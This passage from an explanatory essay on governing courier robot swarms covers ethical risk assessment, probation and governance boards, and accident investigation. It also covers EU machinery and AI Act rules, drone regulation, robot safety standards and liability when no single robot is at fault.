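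Some mitigations conflict with each other or create new risks. Winfield and colleagues rate both distrust and unequal access as high risks. They would reduce distrust through local ownership and improve access through public investment, but they concede that public investment may require a centrally run service instead of community-owned robots. The random parcel checks could use a master key, but anyone who copied it could open all 200 robots.

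Winfield and colleagues quote an earlier description of such assessments as a "subjective process" that depends on a critical and creative team. One inexpensive check would be to have two teams rate the hazards separately. The developer could then start by measuring any hazard that one team rated "low" and the other "high".

### From consultation to the end of service

The assessment is one step in a life cycle that Winfield and colleagues propose for all swarms. The life cycle starts with a stakeholder group, which for the couriers could include residents, council officers, lawyers and environmental groups. The group can reject the idea before anyone designs a robot. If the group accepts it, the designers write the requirements, and a team of designers and stakeholders assesses the ethical risks.

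The designers then run three sets of tests: simulations, trials with real robots and their operators, and verification and validation of both the individual robots and the swarm. If a test fails, they return to the design. Before deployment, the stakeholders and designers review the risk assessment again, because the finished design may have risks that nobody could foresee at the start. Operators learn how to run the robots and the values behind the design.

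Service begins with a probation period, during which a governance board monitors the swarm closely through a dashboard and can inspect the data logs. The board ends probation when unexpected behaviour has become rare enough, and reimposes probation after a serious accident. At the end of service, the owners find a new use for the robots or recycle them.

Probation is good at revealing frequent problems but can miss rare ones. If the robots delay an ambulance once a year on average, there is a 61% chance that no delay will occur during a six-month probation. A summer probation also doesn't test the robots on ice. The board should restart probation whenever the number of robots or their software changes, even if there has been no accident.

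The logs would record each robot's position, battery level, sensor readings, motor commands and behaviour, along with everything the operators did. For a swarm, synchronised clocks matter as much as the data, because if two robots' clocks differ by three seconds, investigators may be unable to tell which robot stopped first and which one reacted.

After an accident or near miss, an independent team would establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The operators could not put the swarm back into service until they had carried out the team's recommendations. If only a few robots behaved oddly, operators could remove and investigate them while the rest kept working.

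Winfield and colleagues knew of no work on investigating swarm accidents. The cause of such an accident is hard to establish because chance affects what a swarm does. Suppose robots jammed the hospital entrance one morning, and one of them had a slow wheel. Investigators could simulate that morning 100 times with the slow wheel and 100 times without it. If the entrance jams in 30 of the runs with the fault and 28 of those without, the wheel probably made little difference, and repairing it would be unlikely to prevent another jam.

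### Who appoints the board, and what it costs

The board would have the power to order changes as well as advise. Its members would be stakeholder representatives, the head of the operations team and at least one independent expert, who would chair it. Winfield and colleagues do not say who appoints them or who pays.

A developer that picked the members could pick people friendly to it. A city council is more accountable to residents, but it may have subsidised the robots and want them to succeed. A national regulator would be more independent but may know little about the street in question. One workable arrangement is that the council appoints the residents' representatives, a regulator appoints the chair, and the operators pay a fee they cannot withhold.

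The proposed board also has a conflict of interest, because it decides when probation ends and appoints the team that investigates accidents. If the robots block the hospital a week after probation, the board's decision may be part of the cause. Winfield and colleagues expect that in a regulated field, the regulator would probably start the investigation of a serious accident. It would be better for an outside body to investigate accidents involving the couriers too, as the Australian and American transport safety bodies did for the light shows.

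The cost per robot depends heavily on how many robots share a board. Suppose nine members each spend two days a month on a six-month probation, at £400 a day. Their 108 days would cost £43,200, or £216 for each of 200 robots. A building that set up a board for its own five robots would pay £8,640 per robot. Its board also could not give orders to the neighbours' robots, which the relays depend on. Communities would therefore need a joint board, and each owner would have to accept its authority before joining the relay.

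Winfield and colleagues leave it to the operations team to withdraw the whole swarm after a serious accident. They would also put contact details on every robot, which works for a lost parcel. But if ten robots from six buildings blocked an ambulance at the hospital, the crew would have six telephone numbers to call. The crew needs one number, answered by someone with the power to move every robot without waiting for a board to meet.

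The board can prepare for this by deciding who may stop the robots, where they go and who may restart them. Withdrawing all 200 at once could fill the streets that the ambulance needs. It would be safer to clear the robots within 100 metres of the entrance and hold the rest where they are, provided they are not in anyone's way. Regular drills would show how long this takes.

### Machinery law in the European Union

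The board and the checklist are proposals, but a developer has to obey the law. The main law for ground robots in the European Union is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The regulation exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so a university team would lose the exemption when its robots moved onto the street.

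The law's definition of machinery treats several machines as one if they serve the same end and are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". This could cover the couriers as a group, since they share a purpose and have to work together to complete a relay, but no one arranges them, and any building can add or withdraw a robot. The lack of a central computer may not exclude them. VDMA's *Marking of Automated Guided Vehicles/Transport Systems* (2022), a German industry guide written under the older law, accepts that the control of such vehicles can be decentralised.

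A company that sells 200 identical robots with relay software would probably struggle to argue that they are unrelated machines. The owners of forty buildings who bought different brands could argue this more easily. If the swarm counts as one machine, somebody has to assess it as a whole. The legal definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes machinery for their own use, so a housing association that combined two brands into one swarm might count as its manufacturer.

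The law is also poorly suited to a swarm that grows. A change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Adding 100 couriers could block the hospital entrance without requiring any of these. The owners might then have no duty under this provision to repeat the assessment, although the main hazard had changed.

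Human supervision has a similar gap. According to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from European makers of farm machinery, an autonomous mobile machine must send information and alerts to its supervisor, who can stop and restart it. The requirement covers one machine and its supervisor, so two hundred robots could each comply while all sending their alerts to the same person.

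Stricter procedures apply to some machines that use AI for safety. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, quotes a requirement for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which could matter for courier robots that keep learning. The *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the assessment procedures for AI. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity rules because the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026. Lawmakers amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but included neither delay.

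The European trade union confederation ETUC argues that assessment does not have to wait for standards. It points out that assessment bodies can already qualify by showing competent staff and sound procedures, and by carrying out demonstrations on test models. For a swarm, the test model would have to be a group of robots.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Winfield and colleagues assumed that swarms would fall under the EU's AI Act and that some would count as "high risk". That is now less straightforward because, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

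The Act's main requirements for other high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A swarm that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, which generally excludes such software.

The amended definition of a "safety component" could miss hazards that arise from robots acting as a group. A component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The lawmakers explain that software meant only to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function. If an AI program on each courier robot picks the quickest handover point, its purpose is efficiency, so the first condition does not apply. If ten robots then crowd the hospital entrance because each program picked it, no program has failed, so the second condition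 may not apply either.

The Commission could close this gap when it writes the new requirements, for example by making manufacturers test the largest group they intend to sell. It can also add a category to the list of machinery that needs the strictest assessment. The category must present a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Swarms would probably meet both of these further conditions. The serious risk is harder to establish, because the Commission must consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and civil swarms have no accident record.

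### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

If the couriers used drones for longer trips, aviation law would apply as well. In the European Union, a flight beyond the pilot's sight usually needs permission from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment of the planned operation. An operator could describe thirty drones as one operation, so the assessment could cover hazards that arise from the group. Since the July amendments, the Commission must also take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

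In the United States, the ordinary rules for small drones (Part 107) require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight and allow each pilot to fly only one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive both limits. In August 2025, it proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal would place more responsibility on the operating company and less on the pilot. Agencies often change a proposal before adopting it, so a developer should plan from the current official text.

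| Rules | Date | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Each machine and its supervisor; the group only if it counts as one machine |
| AI requirements for EU machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Machines and safety components that use AI; details still open |
| EU AI Act, other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Each AI system, its provider and its user |
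| EU drone rules | Already apply | The operator and the planned operation |
| US Part 107 | Already applies | The pilot, normally with one drone |

### Robot safety standards

Manufacturers usually show they comply with machinery law by following harmonised standards. If a product meets a harmonised standard, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) record that a review of around 670 existing standards was nearly complete in April. Reviewers planned to add restrictions where an old standard does not cover a new requirement, such as AI safety.

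Abeywickrama and colleagues developed AERoS in 2023 because robot standards for group hazards were lacking. Some robot standards have changed since then, but this gap very probably still exists.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and its second part covers complete applications and work cells. It can therefore cover several robot arms around one conveyor belt, where an engineer decides in advance what each arm does, but a courier swarm has no such fixed layout.

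ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks and their systems. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, lists it as the specific standard for mobile robots in Europe. The standard comes closest to treating a group of robots as a system, but it excludes areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, which rules out most pavements.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots that assist people directly, such as mobile servant robots. It suits contact with the public better than the other two, but it gives a developer no method for showing that 200 robots will keep an entrance clear.

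A developer could use these standards for brakes, speed and emergency stops, but would then have to argue separately that the group is safe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For a swarm, that includes research on partial failures and jams.

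### Liability when no robot was at fault

Suppose a woman on crutches steps into the road to get round ten waiting courier robots, and a cyclist hits her. The robots belong to six different buildings, and each robot worked as programmed.

To win a negligence claim, she would generally have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The buildings' owners could reply that they had bought approved robots and maintained them. A company that ran the relay service would have a weaker defence if it had ignored three complaints about the entrance. The council might share the blame if it had approved the handover point.

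Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but she would have to show that a product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider how a product can be expected to interact with others used with it, so a robot can be defective without malfunctioning. In this case, the defect could be that the software sets no limit on how many robots may wait at an entrance, and all ten robots would have that defect.

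The Directive also lets a court presume that the product was defective if a defect is likely but the technology is so hard to explain that proving it would be excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the woman can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

A claim is harder to make when the robots come from different makers. If two makers' robots jam only when they meet each other, each maker could blame the other. The claim would be stronger if both had advertised their robots as suitable for shared relays, because they should then have expected the robots to be used together.

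Manufacturers may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence gets weaker for swarms as researchers publish more about how they can fail or cause harm. Bjerknes and Winfield showed in 2013 how one faulty robot can hold back a group, and Hunt and Hauert warned in 2020 that warehouse swarms could block exits.

Hunt and Hauert also mention that a swarm may need public liability insurance. With forty separate policies, an injured person could wait for compensation while the insurers argued about whose robot arrived first. A joint policy for the whole relay would let the insurer compensate her first and settle each building's share afterwards. Every building would have to pay into the policy before its robots could take part.
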